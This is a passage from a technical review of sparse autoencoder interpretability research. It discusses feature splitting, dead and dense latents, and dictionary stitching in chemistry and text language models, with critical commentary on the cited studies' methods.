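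Kenneth and colleagues attribute this largely to latents that track a token's position, because most corruptions leave the token order intact. Left-to-right reading is therefore only one reason why latents depend on how a molecule is written. Kenneth and colleagues used a single dictionary size, so it is unknown whether a larger dictionary would make MolFormer's latents more stable, as in Varadi and colleagues' early layers, or less stable, as in their late layers.

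### Latents for fluorine and urea

One of the latents that Varadi and colleagues examined closely fires on fluorine atoms attached to an aromatic ring, such as benzene, and only weakly on other fluorine atoms. SMILES writes aromatic carbons as a lowercase c, so the difference is visible in the string:

```
aromatic      c1ccc(F)cc1
aliphatic     CCCF
```

If a small dictionary had a single latent for fluorine, splitting would produce this kind of narrower latent. However, the researchers do not list the latents that respond to fluorine at each dictionary size, so there is no evidence that a general fluorine latent came first.

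Another latent fires on the second nitrogen of a urea group, N–C(=O)–N, and most strongly once the whole group has appeared. The two nitrogens play the same role, so which one comes second depends on where the string starts. The latent therefore detects a fragment, but under the rewriting test it could fire on different atoms in the two versions of a molecule.

### Scoring latents against fragments

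Varadi and colleagues found these latents with an automatic search. They listed 31 fragments, such as amides and benzene rings, and scored every latent on how well its activation distinguished a fragment's tokens from the rest of the molecule. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score for one molecule is

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

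where $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ are the latent's average activations inside and outside the fragment, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over all tokens, and $p$ is the share of tokens that belong to the fragment. This is the ordinary correlation between a latent's activation and membership of the fragment, so a perfect detector scores 1.

For each fragment, the researchers compared the best SAE latent with the best direction from other ways of describing the same layer-3 activations. One was a random rotation, which replaces the 512 neurons with 512 perpendicular directions chosen at random. Another was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The table shows 11 of the 31 fragments.

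| Fragment | Best SAE latent | Best random direction | Best PCA direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine on an aromatic ring | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nitrile (C≡N) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Fluorine on an aromatic ring | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Other fluorine | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Ether | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Pyridine | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Pyrimidine | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Piperidine | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
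| Ketone | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Isopropyl | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Amide | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The SAE latents scored highest on 25 of the 31 fragments. The comparison favors the SAE, because it has thousands of latents to choose from while a rotation has only 512 directions. But the extra choice could not explain a gap as large as the one for nitrile, where the rotation scored 0.01 and the SAE 0.44. The largest gaps are therefore good evidence that the SAE found directions that would not turn up by chance.

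Those gaps are mostly for fragments that contain a distinctive token, such as Cl, F or the # that marks a nitrile's triple bond. A latent that detected only the token would do well on these fragments, so a useful extra control would be a rule that fires on the token and ignores its surroundings.

The two rows for fluorine also cannot show whether fluorine has split, because either one general latent or two specialised ones could produce 0.42 in both. The score compares tokens within a single molecule, and a molecule without the fragment contributes nothing because $p$ is zero. The score therefore does not penalise a latent that fires on all fluorine for firing on aliphatic fluorine in a molecule that has no aromatic fluorine. Distinguishing one general latent from two specialised ones requires a score such as F1, calculated over all molecules, which counts firing on the wrong kind of fluorine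 as an error.

A fragment can have a latent even when the score is low. Varadi and colleagues' molecules average about 40 tokens. In a molecule of that length, a latent that fires only on one of a urea group's four atoms scores about 0.5.

### What it means when a random direction wins

Random directions beat the SAE on five fragments: isopropyl, amide, ketone, tert-butyl and piperidine. PCA beat it on pyrimidine. A random direction scored 0.49 on amide despite having no special connection to amides. For these fragments, a high score from an SAE latent would therefore not show that the latent represents the fragment.

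On all five fragments, the best random direction and the best PCA direction have the same score to two decimal places. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it could happen if the activations vary far more along one direction than along any other. That direction would be the first principal component, and projections onto almost every random direction would mostly reflect it. If it happened to separate amide tokens from their neighbours, both methods would have the same score. Removing it from the activations and repeating the comparison would test this explanation.

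Varadi and colleagues also scored the model's raw neurons and reported 0.00 for every fragment. This is very hard to reconcile with the other columns, because each rotated direction is a weighted sum of the neurons. If no neuron correlated with amide tokens, no rotation could reach 0.49. Their plots also show a broad spread of neuron scores. The zeros are probably due to an error or a different calculation, and they should not count as evidence that SAE latents are better detectors than neurons.

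The random rotation is still a more informative control than the neurons, because it shows which fragments are easy to detect along arbitrary directions. It would be even better if it used as many random directions as the SAE has latents. Varadi and colleagues do not report scores for each dictionary size, so they can't show whether the best fragment detectors improve as the dictionary grows.

### Shared bond latents in MolFormer

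The best amide latent in Varadi and colleagues' model scored only 0.22, possibly because amides are split across several latents, as they are in MolFormer. Kenneth and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 3,072 latents and $k=128$ on five of MolFormer's layers. They compared the latents that fired mostly on atoms with a library of almost 5,000 chemical patterns, and kept matches with an F1 of at least 0.5.

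An amide contains a carbon with a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to nitrogen. In a carboxylic acid, the carbon's single bond is to a second oxygen instead. The SAEs seemed to have no separate latents for these two groups. They had latents for the atom pairs C=O, C–N and C–O, which combine as follows:

| Group | C=O latent | C–N latent | C–O latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amide | active | active | |
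| Carboxylic acid | active | | active |

Kenneth and colleagues suggest that this lets the model reuse the same parts in more complicated molecules. But the evidence is about the SAE, and a dictionary of a different size might divide the same activations differently.

The bracket example gives a reason to expect that. A carbon can have seven combinations of these three kinds of bond with at least one present, including ketones, with only the C=O bond, and carbamates, with all three. A small dictionary can cover all seven with three shared latents, while a larger one could have seven fused latents, one for each combination. Suppose the three directions are perpendicular and equally strong, and all the relevant latents fire on the carbon. The L1 penalty for an amide would then be 2 with the shared latents and 1.41 with its own latent. For a carbamate, the penalties would be 3 and 1.73. The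 general C=O latent could disappear, just as the general latent for opening brackets did.

This might not happen in MolFormer, for two reasons. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, so a fused latent helps only by freeing one of the 128 active slots. Since 128 slots is already a lot for activations with only 768 dimensions, freeing one helps little. A lower $k$ would put more pressure on the SAE to use separate amide and acid latents.

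The argument also assumes that the shared latents fire on the same token. The SAE processes each token separately, so if the C=O latent fires on the oxygen and the C–N latent on the nitrogen, using both duplicates nothing on either token. A larger dictionary could still split the C=O latent into one for the oxygen in amides and one for the oxygen in acids, because MolFormer can use the rest of the string to tell them apart.

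No one appears to have tested these predictions on MolFormer. Kenneth and colleagues' library already contains patterns for single atoms within larger groups, so a test would only require training larger SAEs and counting how many latents match "oxygen of an amide" better than "oxygen with a double bond". The layer would have to stay fixed, because latents for atoms in a particular context were already more common in layers 6 and 9 than in earlier layers. Kenneth and colleagues suspect that the small SAE may also be why some latents fire on everything except certain tokens, and they recommend larger dictionaries. Varadi and colleagues note that Adams and colleagues have studied how expansion factor, sparsity and layer affect the latents of ESM-2, a protein language model.

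Kenneth and colleagues describe one MolFormer latent for fluorine and another for chlorine, both of which helped to predict whether the gut absorbs a drug. They do not say that either is limited to aromatic rings. The fluorine latent could therefore be a general one that splits into narrower latents, such as the aromatic-fluorine latent, in a larger dictionary. But MolFormer and the model with the aromatic-fluorine latent differ in architecture, training data and type of SAE, any of which could also explain why their fluorine latents differ.

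### Latents for whole molecules

Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SMI-TED, a model with 289 million parameters that compresses a SMILES string into a single vector and reconstructs the string from it. They trained TopK SAEs with 6,144, 12,288 and 24,576 latents on these vectors. They interpreted only one SAE, with 6,144 latents and $k=80$, so they did not compare interpreted features across dictionary sizes.

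At a given $k$, dictionary size made little difference to how well the SAE preserved the model's performance. Cohen and colleagues suggest that size mainly affects how finely the latents divide the data. They did not compare the latents themselves, and they list feature splitting as a topic for future work.

They did measure how well the best single latent detected each of 14 chemical groups. Because SMI-TED has one vector per molecule, a latent can show only that a molecule contains a group, not which atoms belong to it. The table includes the F1 score from always predicting that the group is present, which follows from how common each group is in the training data.

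| Group | Share of molecules | Best latent | Best neuron | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alkyl carbon | 88.3% | 0.945 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Carbonyl (C=O) | 51.2% | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.677 |
| Hydroxyl | 39.6% | 0.838 | 0.654 | 0.567 |
| Thiol | 1.0% | 0.900 | 0.135 | 0.019 |
| Nitrate | 0.1% | 1.000 | 0.056 | 0.002 |

The score of 0.945 for alkyl carbon is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "yes" scores almost as well. Carbonyl groups are common, yet the best latent for them is only slightly better than the best neuron, while the much rarer nitrates have a latent with a perfect score. Splitting could produce this pattern, because the most common depths separated first in the bracket example. A dictionary of 6,144 latents might have separate latents for the carbonyls in amides, esters and ketones, none of which would cover all carbonyls. A k-sparse probe could test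 this.

The scores for rare groups are less reliable. Cohen and colleagues divided their data into five parts and report the best F1 from any one part. Several scores match simple fractions, such as 0.667 (2/3) and 0.571 (4/7), which suggests that each part contained only a few molecules with the group. A perfect score for nitrate might therefore be based on very few cases.

The intervention experiments are stronger evidence that individual latents affect the model's output. In one example, setting a carbonyl latent to zero and decoding the result gave a molecule with a pentyl chain in place of the carbonyl group. Turning off a fluorine latent replaced the fluorine with a methyl group, a hydroxyl group or another halogen. In a test on 10,000 molecules, 2,501 latents were active, and turning off 749 of them changed at least some molecules into different, valid ones. These results show that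 SMI-TED's decoder uses the latents' directions, but not whether one latent carries all the information about fluorine or whether a larger dictionary would split it among several latents.

In *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller advantage for SAE latents. They trained the NovoMolGen models, which have between 500,000 and a billion parameters. In the 32-million-parameter model, they compared linear probes trained on SAE latents with probes on neurons. The latents were better for seven of ten common chemical groups, by at most 0.04 in F1.

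This does not contradict the large gaps for SMI-TED, because Cohen and colleagues tested latents and neurons one at a time, while Balaji and colleagues' probes could combine them. A test of single neurons will miss a group that is spread over many neurons, but a probe that can add them up will detect it easily. The NovoMolGen comparison can't detect splitting for the same reason, since a probe that can use every latent may do equally well whether amides have one latent or twenty.

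Balaji and colleagues also trained SAEs on the 32-million-parameter model at different stages of its training. For each latent, they found the chemical property it correlated with most strongly. In an early layer, the average of these correlations rose from 0.24 to 0.33 during training. In the middle and late layers, it peaked partway through and then fell slightly. The latents that an SAE finds can therefore change as the model is trained, so a fair comparison of dictionary sizes has to use the same checkpoint.

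## Latents that never fire and latents that fire on most tokens

The number of latents in a dictionary sets only an upper limit on how finely the dictionary can split a property. Some latents never fire, and others fire on so many tokens that researchers often discard them as faults. Both groups depend on dictionary size, and both can make a property look more or less split than it is.

### How latents die

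Training changes a latent only through the tokens on which it fires. For one token, the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to latent $i$'s decoder direction is

$$-2\,z_i\,(x-\hat{x}),$$

which is zero when $z_i$ is zero. The encoder row gets no gradient either, because ReLU is flat below zero. A latent that is off on every token therefore stays off, and so does a TopK latent whose score is never among the $k$ largest. It can fire again only if something else changes its score, such as a shift in the bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ that all latents share.

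The shrinkage from an L1 penalty, described earlier, can silence a latent that makes only small corrections. Under TopK, the main risk factor for latents that never fire is a large dictionary, because the number of active latents per token stays fixed as the dictionary grows. With an L0 of 32, the average latent fires on 3.1 percent of tokens in a dictionary of 1,024 and on 0.02 percent in a dictionary of 131,072. A latent that starts out pointing away from the data may never fire.

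Most latents in the widest dictionaries for the one-layer text model died or nearly died. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) returns to this problem. The share of dead latents reached 90 percent in some of Gao and colleagues' 2024 runs.

*Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026) reports the same trend in a model that outlines tumours in brain scans. They trained SAEs with expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32, and settled on 16. The small dictionaries had broad latents that were hard to interpret, while the larger ones split features more but had a substantially higher share of dead latents.

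Ahmed and colleagues take the dead latents as a sign that the dictionary was larger than necessary. That may be right, but their training loss includes only reconstruction error, with no term to revive dead latents, so the latents could have died even though there was still something for them to represent. Reviving them and checking whether reconstruction error falls would distinguish the two explanations.

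### Reviving dead latents

Resampling, used for the SAE trained on the one-layer text model, periodically reset latents that had not fired for a long time so that they pointed at inputs the SAE reconstructed badly. A later method, ghost gradients, gives dead latents a second output through an exponential function, whose slope is never zero, and trains that output to predict the error left by the live latents.

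TopK SAEs usually rely on an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes as inspired by ghost gradients. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the error that the live latents leave, and let $z_{\text{dead}}$ hold the $k_{\text{aux}}$ largest scores among the latents that currently count as dead. The loss becomes

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e - W_{\text{dec}}\,z_{\text{dead}}\|^2,$$

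with $\alpha$ often set to 1/32. The names are not consistent: *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) calls this loss "Ghost Grad", and reports that it largely prevented the number of dead latents from rising.

AuxK doesn't train every dead latent. The version in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) selects the 256 highest-scoring dead latents and uses only the positive part of each score, so a dead latent with a negative score on every token still gets no gradient. It can get one only if a change in $b_{\text{pre}}$, which the auxiliary term also trains, makes one of its scores positive.

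Gao and colleagues attribute most of their improvement to AuxK combined with tied initialisation, in which each latent's encoder row starts parallel to its decoder direction. With these methods, the number of dead latents in an SAE with 2 million latents rose sharply early in training and then generally fell.

Results at low L0 are mixed. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings*, dead latents appeared only in the SAEs with $k=16$, and all of them had recovered by the end of training. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses synthetic data, dead latents became more common at an L0 of 15 despite the auxiliary loss, especially in Matryoshka SAEs. Many of the latents counted as dead still fired, but too rarely for the test to detect.

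Whether a latent counts as dead therefore depends on the length of the test. *SynthSAEBench* checks 1 million samples, while *Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* uses the last 10 million activations. A latent that fires on one token in a million has a 37 percent chance of being counted as dead in the shorter test and almost no chance in the longer one. In molecules of 40 tokens, that rate is one firing per 25,000 molecules, which is plausible for a rare fragment. AuxK also doesn't apply to latents that fire just often enough to count as live, so *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) adds a similar loss for underused ones.

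How dead latents are revived can affect which values of a property get their own latents. In the bracket example, a single latent for all depths had its largest error on the rarest depth. If resampling picks opening brackets in proportion to their squared error, depth 4 gets 25 percent of the new latents, despite having only 10 percent of the opening brackets, and depth 1 gets 11 percent, despite having half of them. Further training may move these latents, but the rare depths start with a disproportionate share, whereas minimising the average error separated the common depths first.

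### Live dictionary size

Doubling the dictionary may not double the number of latents in use, because some latents are dead. The shares of dead latents below are invented figures for an SAE on 512-dimensional activations.

| Dictionary size | Dead | Live latents | Live expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5% | 1,946 | 3.8 |
| 4,096 | 30% | 2,867 | 5.6 |
| 8,192 | 65% | 2,867 | 5.6 |

Suppose one latent for oxygen splits into three in the dictionary of 4,096 and remains three in the dictionary of 8,192. The last doubling added no live latents, so it did not test whether oxygen would split further. We therefore can't conclude from the stable count that the model has exactly three kinds of oxygen.

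Dead latents also distort recovery rates. If a quarter of the smaller dictionary is dead and matches nothing, a recovery rate of 60 percent means that 80 percent of the live latents survived. The rate could also be too high, because a latent could count as recovered when its direction matches one that never fires, as in the near-parallel pairs that Michaud and colleagues examined.

Models of small languages may have too few distinct patterns to fill a large dictionary. The toy English grammar has only 60 words. If each activation depended only on the current word, 60 latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly, and the other 196 in Hindupur and colleagues' SAEs would not improve the reconstruction. The first layer of Varadi and colleagues' molecule model, where only about 940 latents had a match at any dictionary size, may be an actual case of this.

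However, a small vocabulary can still produce many patterns. In Dyck-(20,10), a token can be an opening or closing bracket of 20 kinds at 10 depths, which gives 400 combinations. If the model represents only these, a dictionary of 1,024 has more latents than it needs. But at depth 10 there are $20^{10}$, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences of unclosed brackets, and if the model represents even part of that sequence at each token, 1,024 latents may be far too few. A plateau in the number of live latents could therefore roughly indicate how much context a layer represents, provided that resampling or AuxK has already revived the dead latents it can.

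### Are dense latents artefacts?

Dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens, are hard to label from the tokens that activate them, and they don't fit the assumption that only a few features are present at once. One view is that they are by-products of SAE training, and some researchers have added penalties to the loss to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), who use the usual threshold of 10 percent of tokens, argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many of them reflect signals that really are present on a large share of tokens.

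Their main test used layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B:

1. Train a TopK SAE and find the subspace that its dense latents span.
2. Remove that subspace from the model's activations and train a new SAE on what remains.
3. For comparison, remove the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents and train another SAE.

The test used dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. At both sizes, removing the dense subspace left almost no dense latents, while removing the other subspace left many. The number of dense latents stabilized within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training did not eliminate them.

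This is good evidence against the idea that SAE training produces dense latents regardless of the activations. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the signals, because an SAE might form dense latents for any direction along which activations vary a lot, useful or not. The comparison matched the number of latents removed, but the dense ones probably carried far more of the variation, so removing them changed the activations more. A fairer control would remove an equal amount of variation. The test also provides little evidence about individual latents because, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, latents that often fire together can span the right subspace while each one points along a mixture of the real signals.

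### Two latents for one line

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues score each latent by

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $e_i$ is the latent's encoder row and $d_i$ its decoder direction. The score is close to 1 when another latent is nearly opposite in both. Most latents that fired on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and for GPT-2 Small as well as Gemma.

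The pairs make sense because a latent's activation can't be negative. If a quantity varies in both directions from the SAE's bias, one latent has to represent the values above the bias and another the values below it.

Bracket depth could produce such a pair. If a model stores depth along a straight line and the bias lies on that line at depth 3, one latent would fire on deeper brackets and another on shallower ones. This would look like a split into "deep" and "shallow", although the model stores a single graded quantity. Dividing it further in a larger dictionary would not lower the loss, because the pair already reconstructs every depth at the lowest possible L1 penalty. The score above can be used to recognise this case before counting the two latents as a split.

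### What dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of the Gemma Scope SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, into six kinds.

| Kind | What it follows | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in either direction |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go the intended way |
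| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 0.2 of the encoder weight lies in the ten such directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | 90 of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens share a letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
| PCA | The direction along which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

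Position latents are the most relevant to structure. Latents for position in a sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, while latents for position in the whole text occur throughout the model. Inserting extra line breaks did not affect one paragraph latent, so it seems to track real paragraphs rather than newline characters. The evidence for position latents is still correlational, but interventions provide stronger evidence for some of the other kinds. For example, removing the direction of one pair of nullspace latents changed how uncertain the model was about the next token.

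Only the PCA latents were compared across dictionary sizes. They remained when the size changed, and not many more appeared, as one would expect since a pair of latents already covers a line.

Even a small number of dense latents can make up a large share of L0. In layer 25, the 21 dense alphabet latents are 20 percent of all dense latents, so about 105 of the 16,384 latents are dense. Each fires on more than a tenth of tokens, so together they account for an average of at least ten active latents per token. Two SAEs with the same L0 may therefore have quite different numbers of active latents left for sparse features.

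The six kinds cover less than half of all dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features, so those may be artefacts.

### Position and "anything but" latents in MolFormer

Kenneth and colleagues found similar latents in MolFormer. They define a position latent as one whose activation rises or falls steadily along the string, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.6 in either direction. These latents are common in layer 1 and become rarer towards layer 12. One in layer 1 fires on non-aromatic carbons, more strongly on later ones, and one in layer 6 fires on closing parentheses, most strongly on the earliest. Because these two latents each respond to one type of token, they can track position without being dense.

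The averages probably overstate how consistently the latents follow position. Kenneth and colleagues compute a correlation for any molecule in which the latent fires on at least three tokens, and a perfect correlation is easy to get when there are only three. They then average the correlations using Fisher's transformation, which stretches values near 1 and sends a perfect correlation to infinity, so the correlations need a cap. With a cap of 0.9999, a latent with a perfect correlation in half the molecules and zero correlation in the rest would average 0.99, and one with perfect correlations in only 14 percent would pass the 0.6 threshold.

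An intervention gives better evidence that the position latents matter. Kenneth and colleagues fed MolFormer rewritten strings and replaced the position latents' activations with their values from the canonical string. Replacing them in layers 1 and 3 greatly reduced the number of other latents in layers 9 and 12 that responded very differently to the two versions. Adding layer 6 reduced the number to one in layer 9 and zero in layer 12. Replacing them in layer 1 alone, however, increased the differences in layer 3. Later layers therefore depend on the directions of these latents, although a control that replaced an equal number of other latents would make the result more convincing.

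Kenneth and colleagues also describe "anything-but-X" latents, which fire on at least 20 percent of tokens but almost never on one class. One in layer 6 almost never fires on carbons, and one in layer 12 almost never fires on parentheses. On cyclohexanol, `C1CCC(O)CC1`, a latent for anything but carbon would fire on 5 of the 11 tokens. Some of the labels are imprecise. A latent in layer 3 fires on almost no aromatic nitrogens, but these make up only 59 percent of the tokens on which it doesn't fire.

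The researchers suggest that these latents may be an artefact of a small dictionary. This fits the bracket example, where one latent in the two-latent dictionary was effectively an "anything but depth 1" latent. Carbon is the most common atom in these molecules, so "anything but carbon" could likewise be a group of rarer tokens that a larger dictionary would separate. But MolFormer's SAE has 3,072 latents, including specific ones for fluorine and chlorine, so a shortage of latents is not an obvious explanation.

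The "anything but carbon" latent could also be one of an opposite pair. If MolFormer has one direction that separates carbon from everything else, an SAE may use one latent for each side. Sun and colleagues' score for opposite pairs could test this on the existing SAE. If the latent has an opposite that fires on carbon, it may remain in a larger dictionary. If it has no opposite, and larger dictionaries replace it with latents for oxygen, nitrogen and parentheses, the small dictionary probably caused it.

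### What a density filter removes

Researchers sometimes discard dense latents before interpreting a dictionary. This is risky for structural properties because many are common by definition. A perfect latent for "opening bracket" fires on half the tokens in balanced strings. "Inside a branch" can cover about half the tokens of a heavily branched molecule. In a grammar with six parts of speech, the average part of speech covers 17 percent of the words.

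A fixed cut-off can also make dictionary size appear to have an effect. The table applies a 10 percent cut-off to the depth latents from the bracket example. Each latent's density is half the share of opening brackets it covers, because half of the tokens are closing brackets.

| Depth latents | Density of each | Left after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | None |
| 2 | 25%, 25% | None |
| 3 | 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% | None |
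| 4 | 25%, 12.5%, 7.5%, 5% | Depths 3 and 4 |

Every dictionary had latents for bracket depth, but the filter removes general latents and keeps the narrow ones that replace them. After filtering, the three smaller dictionaries would seem to have no latents for depth, and the largest would seem to represent only deep brackets.

Among the alphabet latents in Gemma, one that affects next tokens starting with "C" fires on 14 percent of tokens, while one for tokens starting with "Cu" fires on 0.6 percent. Sun and colleagues attribute such differences to feature splitting. A filter that removes latents firing on more than 10 percent of tokens would delete only the "C" latent.

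The same cut-off is also much stricter for small dictionaries, because the average density of a latent is L0 divided by dictionary size. This average is 4.2 percent for MolFormer's SAE, but it could be as high as 12.5 percent for Menon and colleagues' SAEs with 1,024 latents and the same $k$. A 10 percent cut-off would count a latent of that average density as dense.

With brackets and molecules, a researcher can compare each dense latent with the true property instead of filtering by density. F1 is a poor measure because a latent that fires on every token scores 0.67 for "opening bracket" without distinguishing opening brackets from closing ones. The correlation between firing and the property is a better measure because it is 1 for a perfect latent and close to 0 for one that fires on almost every token regardless of the bracket.

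## Is any one dictionary the model's own? Stitching, decomposition and repeated training

Even if depth latents change with dictionary size, one size might still be the right one. Its latents would have to form what Leask and colleagues call a canonical list of units, which is unique (it has no equally good alternative), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). If small dictionaries summarise an idealised set of features, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, a large enough dictionary should come close to such a list.

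Leask and colleagues test completeness by moving latents between dictionaries of different sizes, and atomicity by breaking down the latents of a large dictionary. Other researchers test uniqueness by training the same SAE several times from different random seeds. These experiments all use models of ordinary text, so applying their results to brackets and molecules is an inference.

### Stitching latents into a smaller dictionary

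Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Dictionary size doubled from each SAE to the next, from 768 latents to 98,304. L0 was 35 in the smallest dictionary and between 39 and 44 in the rest, so differences in sparsity can explain little of what follows.

In stitching, the researchers add a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one without retraining either. Let $\hat{x}$ be the smaller SAE's reconstruction, and let the new latent add $z\,d$, where $d$ has length one. The squared error changes by

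$$\|x-\hat{x}-z\,d\|^2-\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 = z^2-2z\,(x-\hat{x})\cdot d.$$

The error therefore falls only if more than half of what the latent adds was missing from the old reconstruction. Leask and colleagues call latents that lower the error "novel latents". They call those that raise it "reconstruction latents", because these repeat or refine something the smaller dictionary already had.

Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers classify latents with the similarity thresholds described earlier, 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. In each model, adding a latent with a similarity below roughly that threshold tends to lower the error, so a threshold that works for one model may fail on another.

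Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43 percent) were novel compared with the smallest, and the rest were reconstruction latents. When the researchers compared dictionaries of equal size, 94 percent of latents had a match above 0.7, so variation between training runs explains only a small part of the 43 percent. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) summarises the finding as about one-third novel latents when a dictionary doubles in size.

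One novel latent fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. Both SAEs have a larger error on inputs where this latent fires than on other inputs, by 0.589 for the smaller SAE and 0.293 for the larger one. The smaller dictionary seems to lack this information, not just represent it coarsely.

Adding all the novel latents lowered the smaller SAE's error by almost 10 percent. The larger SAE's error is 18 percent lower (2.22 versus 2.72), so novel latents account for about half of the improvement. The rest comes from replacing old latents with their counterparts in the larger SAE. The workshop paper *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* reports both novel and reconstruction latents in Pythia-410M too.

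To make the swaps, Leask and colleagues link every pair of latents with a similarity above the threshold and exchange each connected group as a whole. This usually lowers L0. They write in the main text that swaps lower the error on average, but in an appendix caption that swaps generally raise it. For the smallest pair of dictionaries, the numbers above support the main text. Both statements could be true if most swaps raise the error slightly and a few lower it a lot.

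Some latents in the larger dictionary closely matched several latents in the smaller one, which suggests composition rather than splitting. Suppose a small dictionary had the ten separate latents for kind and depth from the bracket example, and a larger one had all 24 fused combinations. If the directions are perpendicular and equally strong, each fused latent has a similarity of 0.707 with each of two old latents, one for kind and one for depth. At a threshold of 0.7, the links would join all 34 latents into one group, so the ten old latents could only be swapped for the 24 new ones all at once.

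### What stitching says about completeness

Stitching gives good evidence that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. The error fell each time the dictionary size doubled, by 18 percent at first and by 6 percent from the seventh dictionary to the eighth. A dictionary with more than 98,304 features could still be complete. Lower error shows that the activations contain more than the smaller SAE captured, but not that the model uses it.

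The similarity shortcut can also misclassify a split as something new. In the bracket example with $a=b=1$, the latent in the one-latent dictionary has similarities of 0.91, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.67 with the fused latents for depths 1 to 4, so at a threshold of 0.7 only the depth-4 latent counts as novel. Adding it would raise the error on depth-4 brackets from 1.145 to 1.345, because it repeats the common direction $u$. A latent for $v_4$ alone would lower the error to 0.345. Both latents identify the same brackets, but stitching treats them differently because the fused one also contains $u$.

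A count of novel latents is therefore a rough guide to how much a larger dictionary adds, and it is least reliable for rare values of a property.

### Breaking latents down with a second autoencoder

To test whether SAE latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. These directions replaced the activation vectors used in ordinary training. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used an average of four per direction.

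Their best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, a forum post by Bart, Michael and Patrick on the same work, lists the latent's six meta-latents and how strongly each one fires.

| Meta-latent | Activation |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
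| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

The last row shows a structural property. The Einstein latent contains part of the direction for a capital E, just as Chanin and colleagues' latent for "short" contained part of the direction for the letter S. Similarly, a latent for rugby has a meta-latent for words starting with R.

The decomposition is far from exact. The meta-SAE explained 55.47 percent of the variance across all 49,152 directions. If the six directions in the table have length one and are roughly perpendicular, they account for only about 37 percent of the squared length of the Einstein direction, ignoring the meta-SAE's bias. The rest might be noise or whatever separates Einstein from other famous German scientists. A meta-SAE trained on the fused bracket latents could likewise find the common direction $u$ and leave the depth directions in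 its error. That would show that the latents share a component, but not that they consist only of shared components.

Leask and colleagues also tested how informative the meta-latents are. They gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from five. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The four wrong descriptions came from random latents, so the test was fairly easy. Distinguishing between similar latents, such as those for Einstein and Edison, would have been a harder test of whether the meta-latents capture what is specific to a latent.

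Some evidence from interventions suggests that GPT-2 can use the components separately. The 49,152-latent dictionary has a single latent for Tokyo and another for Paris, so swapping them replaces the whole city. Bart and colleagues found a combination of meta-latents that pushed GPT-2 towards giving Tokyo's language as French and its currency as the euro, while still placing the city in Japan. Their case study was informal and covered three cities, and they did not check how the edit affected the rest of the model's behaviour.

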